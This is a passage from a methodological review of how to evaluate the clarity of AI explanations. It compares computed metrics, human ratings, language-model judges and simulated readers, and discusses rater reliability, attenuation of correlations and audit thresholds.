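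The researchers defend their study by arguing that a metric good enough to replace people would show a large correlation, which the study could detect. This is a fair argument against replacing people with any of the seven metrics, but it is less convincing as a reason to call the metrics useless, since a true correlation of 0.4 in one dataset might help a bank discard its worst letters. The analysis of all 85 explanations is more precise. For a metric with a correlation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.31. But that analysis mixes datasets in which a metric may have opposite effects that cancel out. Considerable disagreement among the raters would also have weakened every correlation.

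Combining the metrics didn't help. The researchers trained five types of statistical model to predict ratings from each of the 127 combinations of the seven metrics, and tested each model on explanations not used to train it. They measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for anything worse. Linear models averaged −1.25, and even the best type, random forests, averaged −0.47.

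The example they describe in detail is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. Random forests predicted it slightly better than guessing the average for 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics. The best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, but that score is partly due to luck because it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations. Using more than three or four metrics made predictions worse.

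These failures are only weak evidence that the metrics are uninformative. In each round of testing, a model for heart disease learned from only 20 explanations. With up to seven metrics as inputs, it could easily pick up accidental patterns and do worse than guessing the average, even if the metrics contained some useful information. Liedeker and colleagues estimate that they would need about 89 explanations per dataset to detect a combination of metrics that explained 15% of the variation.

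### Heatmaps ranked in three ways

Liedeker and colleagues compared metrics only with ratings, which are an uncertain guide to understanding. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) also tested what people could do. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which mainly highlights edges.

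For each of 12 image classes, participants studied three pictures with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of images in that class the model labelled correctly, then judged whether it would label each of six new images correctly. Afterwards they rated their trust and satisfaction.

The researchers also calculated seven metrics, three of which concern faithfulness. Insertion restores the pixels of a blurred image in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's confidence rises. Deletion removes pixels in the same order and tracks how quickly confidence falls. Monotonicity checks whether confidence rises in line with the heatmap's values. The other four are sensitivity, entropy, sparseness and the "energy pointing game", which is the share of the highlighting that falls inside a box drawn around the object.

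| Method | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Average error in estimating accuracy | Wrong judgements about new images | Metrics on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.98 | 18.1 points | 37% | Insertion, sparseness |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.91 | 20.3 points | 39% | Deletion, monotonicity, entropy, pointing game |
| LIME | 3.87 | 21.3 points | 40% | Sensitivity |

Satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the methods. In the tests, people with Grad-CAM estimated the model's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, and judged new images significantly better than the LIME group. The metrics favoured Guided Backpropagation. A developer would therefore have chosen Grad-CAM based on the tests and Guided Backpropagation based on the metrics, but would have had no basis for choosing from satisfaction and trust.

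The tests showed small differences of two or three percentage points, and "best on four of seven metrics" depends on which seven the researchers chose. The three faithfulness metrics also disagreed, since Grad-CAM did better on insertion and Guided Backpropagation did better on the other two. Such disagreement is common. Liedeker and colleagues cite a benchmark, M4, in which widely used faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly and could rank methods in contradictory orders.

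Kares and colleagues may also have interpreted one of the metrics backwards. They treat low sparseness, like low entropy, as a sign of a concise heatmap, yet the two metrics rank the three methods in opposite orders. In a widely used version of sparseness, based on the Gini index, a higher value means that the highlighting is concentrated in fewer pixels. If they used that version, Guided Backpropagation was best on five metrics and Grad-CAM on one.

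This would also change their most surprising result. Within each group, the researchers tested whether people made smaller errors in estimating accuracy when the heatmaps had better metric scores. Of 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 were significant, but in seven of those, better scores went with larger errors. Two of the seven involved sparseness. With that metric reversed, better scores would go with smaller errors in seven results and larger errors in five, so they would no longer mostly go with worse understanding. The sensitivity results would still be puzzling, because people with Grad-CAM or LIME did better when the heatmaps were less stable.

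None of these associations is very secure, because each rests on only 12 classes. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. Suppose a participant always guesses that the model is right 80% of the time. Their error will be 5 points for a class where the model's true accuracy is 85%, and 40 points for one where it is 40%. Any metric that happened to be high for the classes the model often got wrong would then seem to harm understanding, even if the participant had ignored the heatmaps.

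The pointing game has the strongest evidence of being useful, since better scores went with smaller errors for two methods and showed no significant effect for the third. Deletion had similar results. However, Kares and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which metrics like the pointing game didn't indicate how well people could judge a model's predictions. They also note that Colin and colleagues, who tested heatmaps of huskies, leaves and foxes, found no link between faithfulness metrics and how well people learned to predict the model.

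### Explanations that carry over to other models

A more encouraging result comes from large reasoning models, language models that write out their steps before they answer. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) scores this reasoning by how well it carries over from one model to others. People rated the same reasoning for how clear the steps were, how easy they were to follow, how confident the text made them, and which was best overall. Reasoning that produced more consistent results across models also got higher ratings, and consistency predicted the ratings better than accuracy did.

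The researchers caution that the comparison covers only four models or combinations of models. Scores unrelated to the ratings would put all four in the same order as the ratings by chance one time in 24. Still, the score differs from a count of rules or syllables because, like FADE's clarity, it depends on what a reader can do with the text, although the reader is a language model.

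## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Researchers use language models in place of people in two ways. A judge model rates an explanation, as a person with a questionnaire would. For example, a bank could ask it to rate the clarity of a rejection letter from 1 to 5. A simulated reader uses the explanation to predict what the explained model will do, as a person in a simulation test would, and its accuracy becomes the explanation's score. Each method shares the problems of the human measure it replaces, and researchers also have to show that its results hold for people.

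The main advantage of using a language model is that it costs less than recruiting people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran simulated readers through 24,560 combinations of explanation, model and dataset for about $7. The hotel-review study, which used human participants, cost about $4,000.

### How simulated reading works

For the loan model, the procedure in *ConSim* would go like this:

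1. The simulated reader gets a description of the task, sometimes with a global explanation, such as a list of the features that matter most to the model.
2. It sees past applicants and the model's decisions, sometimes with an explanation of each decision.
3. It predicts the model's decisions about new applicants, without explanations.
4. The researcher repeats the test with the same applicants but leaves out all the explanations.

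Step 4 serves the same purpose as the comparison group in a human test. It needs no extra participants, because a language model can start the second test with no memory of the first.

An explanation can also leak the answer, which raises the score without showing how the model works. Leaving explanations out of step 3 only partly prevents this, because explanations in the earlier steps may contain facts about the task that would help anyone answer. If a reader learns from the bank's letter that people with high debts seldom repay, they can use this to judge for themselves whether new applicants will repay, and their answers will often match the bank's model.

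### Attributions and the model's own reasoning

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared feature attributions put into words with language models' explanations of their own answers. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The researchers formed 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in each pair about the same passage. The simulated reader, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

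| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
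| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the reader of Llama's explanations, the reasoning again helped most and the influential sentence was again the best form of attribution.

Some of these results are hard to explain if the score measures how much a reader has learned. Adding the influential words to the influential sentence gave the reader more information, yet the gain fell for all three models. Rewriting the attributions as one fluent sentence removed most of the benefit. A person might well find the fluent version clearer, but the experiment did not test this with human readers.

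Leakage also accounts for much of the large gains from the models' reasoning. When Hong and Roth gave the reader Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for predicting Llama's own answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help the reader predict any competent model's answers.

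One of their examples shows how such information can also mislead. Llama and the other models sometimes answered questions that had no answer in the passage. In this case, the reasoning included the claim that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a man called Kusala, and the second question was who killed Tugh Temür. Without the reasoning, the reader correctly predicted that the model would answer "El Temür", but with it, the reader wrongly predicted that the model would find no answer. The wrong prediction was sensible, since the reasoning was about a different man's death.

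### Readers that already know the answer

The *ConSim* experiments tested concept explanations, using concepts that a program had extracted from the network. For a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies, one concept might be a group of words about teeth. Three simulated readers, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini, ranked the methods of extracting concepts in nearly the same order. But Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank them similarly.

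When GPT-4o-mini saw the real names of the professions, the explanations made no detectable difference, probably because the model could classify the biographies without them. The researchers therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and the explanations then helped considerably.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up that used four smaller language models as readers, revealed problems with both versions of the test. As Hase and Bansal advise, the explained model was wrong in half of the test cases, so always giving the right answer would score only 50%. But readers given only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. They must therefore have reproduced at least 40% of the model's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7) without any information about the model. Balancing the test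 cases in this way is evidently not enough when the reader tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

When the names were visible, poor explanations could score as well as good ones. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method's main concept for dentists contained words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", and these words counted as evidence against the dentist class. Readers averaged 71.2% with each method.

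Hiding the names created a new leak. The researchers added a deliberately empty explanation that only named the class, and it outperformed every real method. In the loan example, this would be like revealing that Class_0 means "rejected". That doesn't explain how the bank decides, but it lets the reader decode the labels and then judge the applicants for itself.

Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation of this kind in every anonymised test, to show how high a score leakage alone can produce. They also recommend using more cases that the explained model gets wrong, several different readers, and tasks the readers can't easily solve alone. Their results support the last recommendation, since explanations helped most when readers had to tell apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. The readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering,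 so larger models might make better use of explanations.

Stronger readers did no better in a study of behaviour that is harder to guess. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for surprising behaviour in language models and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The simulated reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers already knew the answer from running each edit.

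Some readers could also consult one of three tools that describe what is happening inside a network. None of the tools improved predictions compared with reading the conversation alone, and this held with both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. The tools' output did change the readers' answers, but it helped in some cases and misled them in others. One likely reason is that the output seldom connected cause and effect. For edits that did change the behaviour, the causal link appeared explicitly in one tool's output only 0.6% of the time.

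### Simulated readers compared with people

A simulated reader's score is useful for measuring clarity only if explanations that help the simulated reader also help people. Hong and Roth gave similar tests to simulated and human readers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). Readers saw a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, with and without the model's explanation of the first answer.

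The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models simulated the readers, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Those averages include explanations by two models besides GPT-4, so the comparison with people is not exact, but the gap is very wide.

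Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The simulated readers could apparently decline to predict, whereas people always had to guess. On one type of question, the weaker simulated reader was only 40.5% accurate without explanations. That is worse than chance, which would make sense if refusals counted as errors. If they did, an explanation could have raised the score just by making the reader answer more often.

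The simulated reader's prediction also matched the human participant's only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random answers. To tell whether this makes the model a poor substitute for a person, we would need to know how often two people made the same prediction.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results. The study repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne with seven language models in place of the human participants. The explanations were for an app's predictions of whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was, predicted the app's output for new cases, and rated their confidence.

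The original experiment had nine statistical outcomes, such as whether counterfactual explanations were rated more helpful than causal ones. The two best models reproduced six. Chance could explain this result, since a model with a 50% chance of matching each outcome would match six or more about a quarter of the time, and the researchers tried seven models. But the matches followed a pattern, with all the models doing best on the prediction tasks and worst on confidence. Qwen 2 72B, one of the two best, matched every prediction outcome. This suggests that simulated readers may be better substitutes for people in prediction tests than in ratings. However, the original experiment may have been in the models' training data, and the models' scores still differed from people's, especially for the unfamiliar chemicals.

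### Judge models and yes-or-no criteria

In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) tested a judge model against experts. They used language models to explain another model's predictions of whether students would pass an online course. They gave the language models eight different sets of instructions, most based on social science theories. After a one-hour workshop, three experts answered yes-or-no questions about 48 of the explanations, such as whether the text used the model's prediction correctly. The experts' agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.71.

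GPT-4o answered the same questions and matched the human answers 94.68% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and about 91.5% of the answers across the whole study were yes. If GPT-4o and the experts both said yes that often, they would agree 84% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.66. That is still close to the experts' agreement with one another, so GPT-4o was a reasonable substitute for a fourth expert on these questions.

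GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell to 82.22% on explanations written to a basic contrastive instruction ("Why P rather than Q?"). By the same method, that gives a kappa of only about 0.3. GPT-4o was much stricter than the experts on these explanations. Swamy and colleagues considered the errors acceptable because they were on the strict side, but a judge that is too strict about only one type of explanation will rank that type too low.

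Agreement on such criteria doesn't establish agreement on clarity. A judge can check whether a text uses the model's prediction correctly by comparing the two, without considering who will read it. The experts agreed less with each other (kappa 0.52) on a vaguer question, whether the text took the course's content into account. Whether a struggling student would find the text clear is an even vaguer question, and the experts were not struggling students themselves.

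Because of the high agreement, Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o alone to judge the short final versions meant for students. The criteria for these versions were different and included whether the text was concise enough to read within five minutes. But the instructions had already limited each text to 200 words, which takes about a minute to read, so almost any text would pass. High scores on this criterion are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the explanations were understandable.

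### Remaining objections

A judge model may favour text written in its own style. GPT-4o's scores for explanations written by GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B offer a rough check. It scored its own longer reports highest, but it scored Llama's short versions slightly above its own (99.8% compared with 99.2%). This shows no consistent bias, though only human ratings of the same texts could show whether the scores were fair. Using judges from several developers would reduce the risk of bias. Simulated readers carry less of this risk because they are not asked which text they prefer.

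A model may also follow an explanation that a person couldn't. For example, it could probably do the eight-feature sum that was too hard for people in the apartment-price study. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest using models to refine explanations before recruiting doctors or other experts. This seems sensible for finding missing information, but riskier for deciding how much detail people can handle.

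A single model gives one opinion, but human readers differ. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues tried treating each run of a model as a separate participant. This usually matched the human results less closely than averaging several runs did, and never more closely. Runs of the same model differ because it generates text with some randomness, whereas a loan applicant and an engineer differ in what they know and want. A researcher could instruct the model to respond as an applicant who has never heard of a SHAP value, but would still have to compare its answers with those of real applicants.

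## What does disagreement among raters mean for an objective metric?

Anyone who runs a computed metric gets the same score, which can make it look more objective than a panel of readers. Researchers still have to show that the score measures clarity, usually by correlating it with people's ratings. If two borrowers disagree about how clear a bank's letter is, no single score can match both of their ratings. Disagreement among raters therefore limits how well even a perfect metric can correlate with their ratings.

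### How noise weakens a correlation

In 1904, Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for measurement error, as Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*. Errors in either measure weaken the correlation between them, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

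A metric that always gives the same explanation the same score has a reliability of 1, so its highest possible correlation with people's ratings depends only on how reliable those ratings are. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.10, a metric that tracks clarity perfectly will correlate with them at √0.10, or about 0.32, and any other metric will have a lower correlation.

Two borrowers' ratings would correlate with each other at only 0.10, because both contain noise. A metric that correlates at only 0.20 with one borrower's ratings can therefore still be useful, since it predicts them better than another borrower's ratings would.

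*MedSkillAudit* (2026), a framework for auditing the medical research skills of AI agents, reports a reliability of 0.30 for one expert's scores and treats it as a "realistic reference ceiling" for an automated score. That is a sensible standard for replacing one of the experts, but a good metric could exceed it, because at that reliability a perfect metric would correlate with one expert's scores at about 0.55. The 95% confidence interval for the reliability ran from 0.08 to 0.49, so the limit on that correlation could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.70.

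Averaging several people's ratings raises the limit. Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula in 1910:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the reliability of one rater. This is the earlier formula for the intraclass correlation of an average, in a different form. The table shows the results when *r* is 0.10.

| Raters per explanation | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
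|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Extra raters add little once reliability reaches 0.80, but many studies of explanations fall far below that. When Chouman and colleagues had nine people rate how comprehensible answers about the face network were, the reliability was 0.046 for one rater and 0.301 for the average of all nine. Even a perfect metric would correlate with those averages at only 0.55, and reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 83 raters.

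Finding different raters can help more than adding raters. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) collected ratings of the clarity and informativeness of explanations of why a text was hateful. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 for a first group of crowd workers and 0.35 for the ratings it finally used. If alpha is a rough guide to the reliability of one rater, reaching 0.80 would take 25 raters like the first group but only eight like the second. But a study that changes its raters until they agree may end up with people who resemble each other more than they resemble the real audience.

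Testing the metric on more explanations gives a more precise estimate of the correlation, but it doesn't raise the limit.

### A bad metric or bad ratings?

To judge a metric by its correlation with people's average ratings, readers also need to know how reliable those ratings are. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.40. A reader can estimate the true correlation by dividing 0.40 by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.73, the result is 0.47, and the metric misses most of what the raters agree on. If the reliability is 0.20, the result is 0.89, and the metric may be very good.

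Liedeker and colleagues found that most metrics for counterfactual explanations were nearly unrelated to people's ratings. They calculated the reliability of those ratings but describe it only in words, as low for individuals and "higher but still modest" for averages of about 24 people. Their best metric had a correlation of 0.307 with overall quality. After correction for unreliability in the averaged ratings, the correlation would be 0.36 if the reliability of one rater was 0.10, but 0.54 if it was 0.02.

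The average ratings suggest that noise was a serious problem in some of the data. Across the 30 mushroom explanations, average understandability had a standard deviation of only 0.16 on a four-point scale. Random disagreement among 24 raters would alone produce that much variation if individual ratings of the same explanation had a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is plausible. The mushroom explanations may therefore hardly have differed in understandability, in which case a metric could have predicted those ratings only by luck. The clearest correlations for mushrooms were with other ratings, such as satisfaction.

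Corrected correlations are unstable, so they should be interpreted with caution. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated psychological tests whose true correlation was 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation can't exceed 1. A study should therefore publish the original correlation alongside the corrected one.

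The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) points out that a weak correlation may also mean that the metric and the raters are measuring different things. A count of overlapping rules could measure ambiguity very well and still be only weakly related to how satisfied people are with a letter.

A strong correlation between ratings and a metric can also mislead. The attenuation formula, which corrects a correlation for measurement error, assumes that errors in the ratings are unrelated to errors in the metric. If raters give high marks to anything short, and the metric rewards low word counts, the ratings and the metric will agree closely even when the short explanations leave out the reason for the decision.

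### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging works when disagreement is random. It doesn't work when groups of readers need different things. Suppose loan officers, who are trained in lending, and applicants, who are not, rate two letters:

| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Every loan officer | 5 | 3 |
| Every applicant | 3 | 5 |
| Average with equal numbers of each | 4 | 4 |
| Average with three officers for every applicant | 4.5 | 3.5 |

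With equal numbers of officers and applicants, both letters average 4. A metric trained on these averages would rate the letters as equally clear, though neither group does. Adding a thousand raters in the same proportions would not change this. If officers outnumber applicants, letter A averages higher, and adding raters only makes the bank more confident in the wrong letter for its customers.

A study can detect this problem by calculating the reliability of the average ratings within each group and then correlating the two groups' averages. Suppose the reliability is 0.80 in each group, but the officers' averages correlate with the applicants' at only 0.20. Correcting for noise gives 0.20 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.25, so the groups want different things. A single reliability coefficient calculated across all raters would be low, and a researcher might mistake the difference between the groups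 for careless rating.

Averaging also preserves any mistake that the raters share. If every applicant gives 5 out of 5 to the letter that falsely blames short employment, adding raters will not correct the score.

If people overestimated their understanding by the same amount for every explanation, the order of the ratings would still be right. A metric trained on those ratings could identify the clearer of two explanations, but it couldn't determine whether either was clear enough. It would be worse if some explanations created more false confidence than others, because the metric would then learn to give those explanations higher scores for it.

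### Should researchers replace the ratings?

Raters can share the illusion that they understand an explanation. One way to avoid this problem is to check metrics against what readers show they understand, rather than against ratings. The case for this is strong, because a metric of how clear an explanation is to readers should predict what they can do with it.

Test results are noisy too, and attenuation affects them in the same way. Suppose readers predict a model's decisions correctly 65% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between explanations. The variance between explanations is 0.0025, while the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer about one explanation is about 0.225, so the reliability of one answer is only about 0.01. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 360 answers per explanation, for instance from 18 people answering 20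 questions each, and more if people differ in ability. Each person could also test only one explanation of a given model, because they would remember what they had learned from it when they studied the next, whereas a person giving ratings can judge a dozen.

Others defend ratings as a record of how people experience explanations. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) reports weighted kappas of 0.30 to 0.42 for ratings of correctness, utility and consistency. The paper acknowledges that many people would blame careless raters for such low agreement, but argues that clean labels were not the goal, because human assessment of explanations is itself noisy and subjective. This is persuasive if the aim is to record people's experience. A bank should want to know if half its customers find a letter confusing, even if the other half don't. But a metric that predicts such ratings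 measures how readers feel about an explanation, and its designers should describe it that way. Noise in the ratings also limits how well anyone can check the metric.

Another option is to report the disagreement itself. Chouman and colleagues recommend giving separate results for each level of expertise. A metric could also predict the distribution of ratings, such as the share of applicants who would rate a letter 1 or 2. A letter that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half of readers rate 1 and half rate 5, but the bank would need to fix the two letters differently. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) models each annotator's explanations separately.

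This approach only makes sense if the differences are stable. A simple check is to have the same people rate the same explanations again a few weeks later. If an applicant who gave a letter 2 now gives it 5, the original disagreement was partly noise. Separate results also require more people. If one rater has a reliability of 0.10, dividing 24 raters into two groups of 12 lowers the reliability of the average rating from 0.73 to 0.57 in each group. Expertise may also be the wrong way to divide them, since most of the disagreement in the study by Chouman and colleagues was not between levels of expertise.

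### Do people agree more about rankings?

Many researchers hope that people who score explanations differently will still agree about which of two is better. Scores do vary for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one annotator used the extreme scores of 1 and 5 eight times as often as another. When annotators compared pairs instead, their individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, a modest improvement over 0.71 to 0.87 with scores.

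*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) gives similar evidence about explanations. Krippendorff's alpha for readability was 0.12 and rose only to 0.23 after the researchers adjusted for differences in how raters used the scale, so most of the disagreement remained. The researchers also report that raters ranked the methods in a reasonably stable order, as measured by Kendall's W.

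Studies that asked for rankings directly have been less encouraging. Sun had participants rank several versions of each explanation and reports "moderate to low" agreement (Kendall's W), which Sun attributes to the difficulty of the task and differences in how people perceived the information. In the fact-checking study by Atanasova and colleagues, alpha for rankings was no higher than 0.32.

Naagarajan and colleagues make the boldest claim, that their experts agreed on relative quality even though they disagreed on scores. Their evidence is that most choices favoured the new method, but a majority is compatible with almost any level of agreement. The experts could all have preferred the method in the same scenarios, or each could have chosen independently of the others. An agreement coefficient for the comparisons would show how much the experts agreed, but the paper doesn't give one. Also,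 none of the comparisons was about clarity.

Two raters can rank methods in the same order even when one of them sees almost no difference between the methods. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, two annotators judged whether the output of three methods made sense, each making 200 judgements per method. Both ranked the methods in the same order, but the first annotator approved 45.5%, 43.5% and 27.0% of the output, while the second approved 46.0%, 45.5% and 45.0%. The second annotator gave each method only one more approval than the method ranked below it.

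Whether rankings are good enough depends on what the metric is for. A developer choosing between two explanation methods only needs to know which is better on average, and people can often agree on that when the difference is large. But a bank that wants to score every explanation letter before sending it needs a metric that works for individual letters. Ranking three methods in the same order as people do is weak evidence that a metric can do this, because a metric unrelated to clarity would match that order by chance one time in six.

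### An audit rule

These problems also affect audits. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) presents an assessment catalogue from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany for developers and auditors of AI systems. One of its suggested criteria is that a "significant proportion" of the people consulted confirm that the explanations are clear and comprehensible. This criterion applies to explanations of how the system works and to explanations of individual outputs.

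The catalogue has sensible safeguards. Testers should have qualifications similar to the expected audience's, and anyone who runs a study must document its questions, participants and results. A separate criterion covers whether an explanation accurately reflects the system. But developers can choose different criteria if they justify them, and the rule on clarity leaves several things unspecified.

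A requirement that a "significant" proportion of users find an explanation clear doesn't specify what proportion is enough or how many people to ask. If seven of ten applicants call a bank's letter clear, the 95% confidence interval for all applicants runs from 35% to 93%. An auditor might read "significant" statistically and require a proportion significantly above half. In a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, at least nine of ten people would have to call the letter clear, or at least 59 of 100. A bank could then pass with a lower percentage by recruiting more people.

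The rule also leaves open what counts as confirmation. A tester could tick "yes", give a rating of at least 4, or correctly name the reason for the decision. Yes-or-no answers may be especially unreliable. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined ratings of the reasons people gave for their forecasts. On a five-point scale, pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.33. When the researchers reduced the same ratings to two categories, above 3 or not, the correlation fell to 0.15. An audit has to end in a pass or a fail, but it can collect more detailed answers first.

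A bank could also hide a problem by combining groups. Suppose it asks 80 loan officers and 20 applicants whether the letter is clear. If 70 officers and five applicants say yes, the overall figure is 75%, although three-quarters of the applicants disagree. Applying the rule to each group separately would prevent this, but an explanation could still pass because people in a group wrongly believe they understand it. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 37% of people shown the least faithful heatmaps said they understood the AI, so a threshold of one-third would have passed those heatmaps unless the auditor also applied the criterion on accuracy.

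*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, leaves developers to define and justify a threshold for each application. But its reporting card names the audience and the task, and the researchers suggest comparing people's performance with and without the explanation. A bank could adapt this into a stricter rule, for example that at least 80% of rejected applicants can name the reason after reading the letter. To allow for chance, an auditor could require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 80%. Choosing that figure would still mean deciding how many confused customers are acceptable.

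### What a study would have to report

To support a claim that a metric measures clarity, a study would have to report at least the following:

- **The audience and the question.** "Clear to you" and "clear to a customer" can produce different ratings.
- **The range of explanations.** Some should be deliberately bad, to avoid a restricted range.
- **Who rated what.** If different people rate different explanations, a strict panel can make a good letter look bad, and the reliability coefficient has to take this into account.
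- **Reliability for one rater and for the average, separately for each audience.** *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022), a study of doctors, reports 0.794 for the average. That would imply 0.28 for one rater if ten doctors took part, but 0.07 if 50 did.
- **The original correlation and the highest one possible, with confidence intervals.** *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for machine-written text, describes research on summaries in which the intervals were wide.
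- **Results on new explanations and a new dataset.** These should include a comparison with something trivial, such as word count.

Publishing the individual ratings would let others check the reliability. They could divide the raters at random into two halves and correlate the halves' averages. If this correlation is *c*, the reliability for all the raters together is 2*c* / (1 + *c*). For example, a correlation of 0.57 between two halves of 12 raters each gives a reliability of 0.73. The method is less certain for pairwise choices. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* notes that the correlation between halves understates the reliability of such choices, and that the formula was designed for tests made up of separate items.

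The correlation should also be between scores for individual explanations. Chouman and colleagues compared the average human rating for each quality with the average ratings from two judge models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.1. They conclude that people and models rank the qualities consistently, with comprehensibility and coherence highest, but people ranked comprehensibility only fifth of seven for the face network. Even identical rankings would show only that the human and model ratings agree on the explanations' general strengths and weaknesses, not on which explanations are clear.

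Finally, the study would need to test how well readers can predict the bank's decisions, with a comparison group that sees no explanation. The most informative cases are those where the metric and the ratings disagree. If one letter scores higher on the metric but applicants rate another higher, researchers can give each letter to a separate group and see which group predicts better. If the letters with higher metric scores usually lead to better predictions, low agreement with ratings is no longer a reason to reject the metric. If the letters applicants rated higher usually do, the metric is missing something that readers can recognise.
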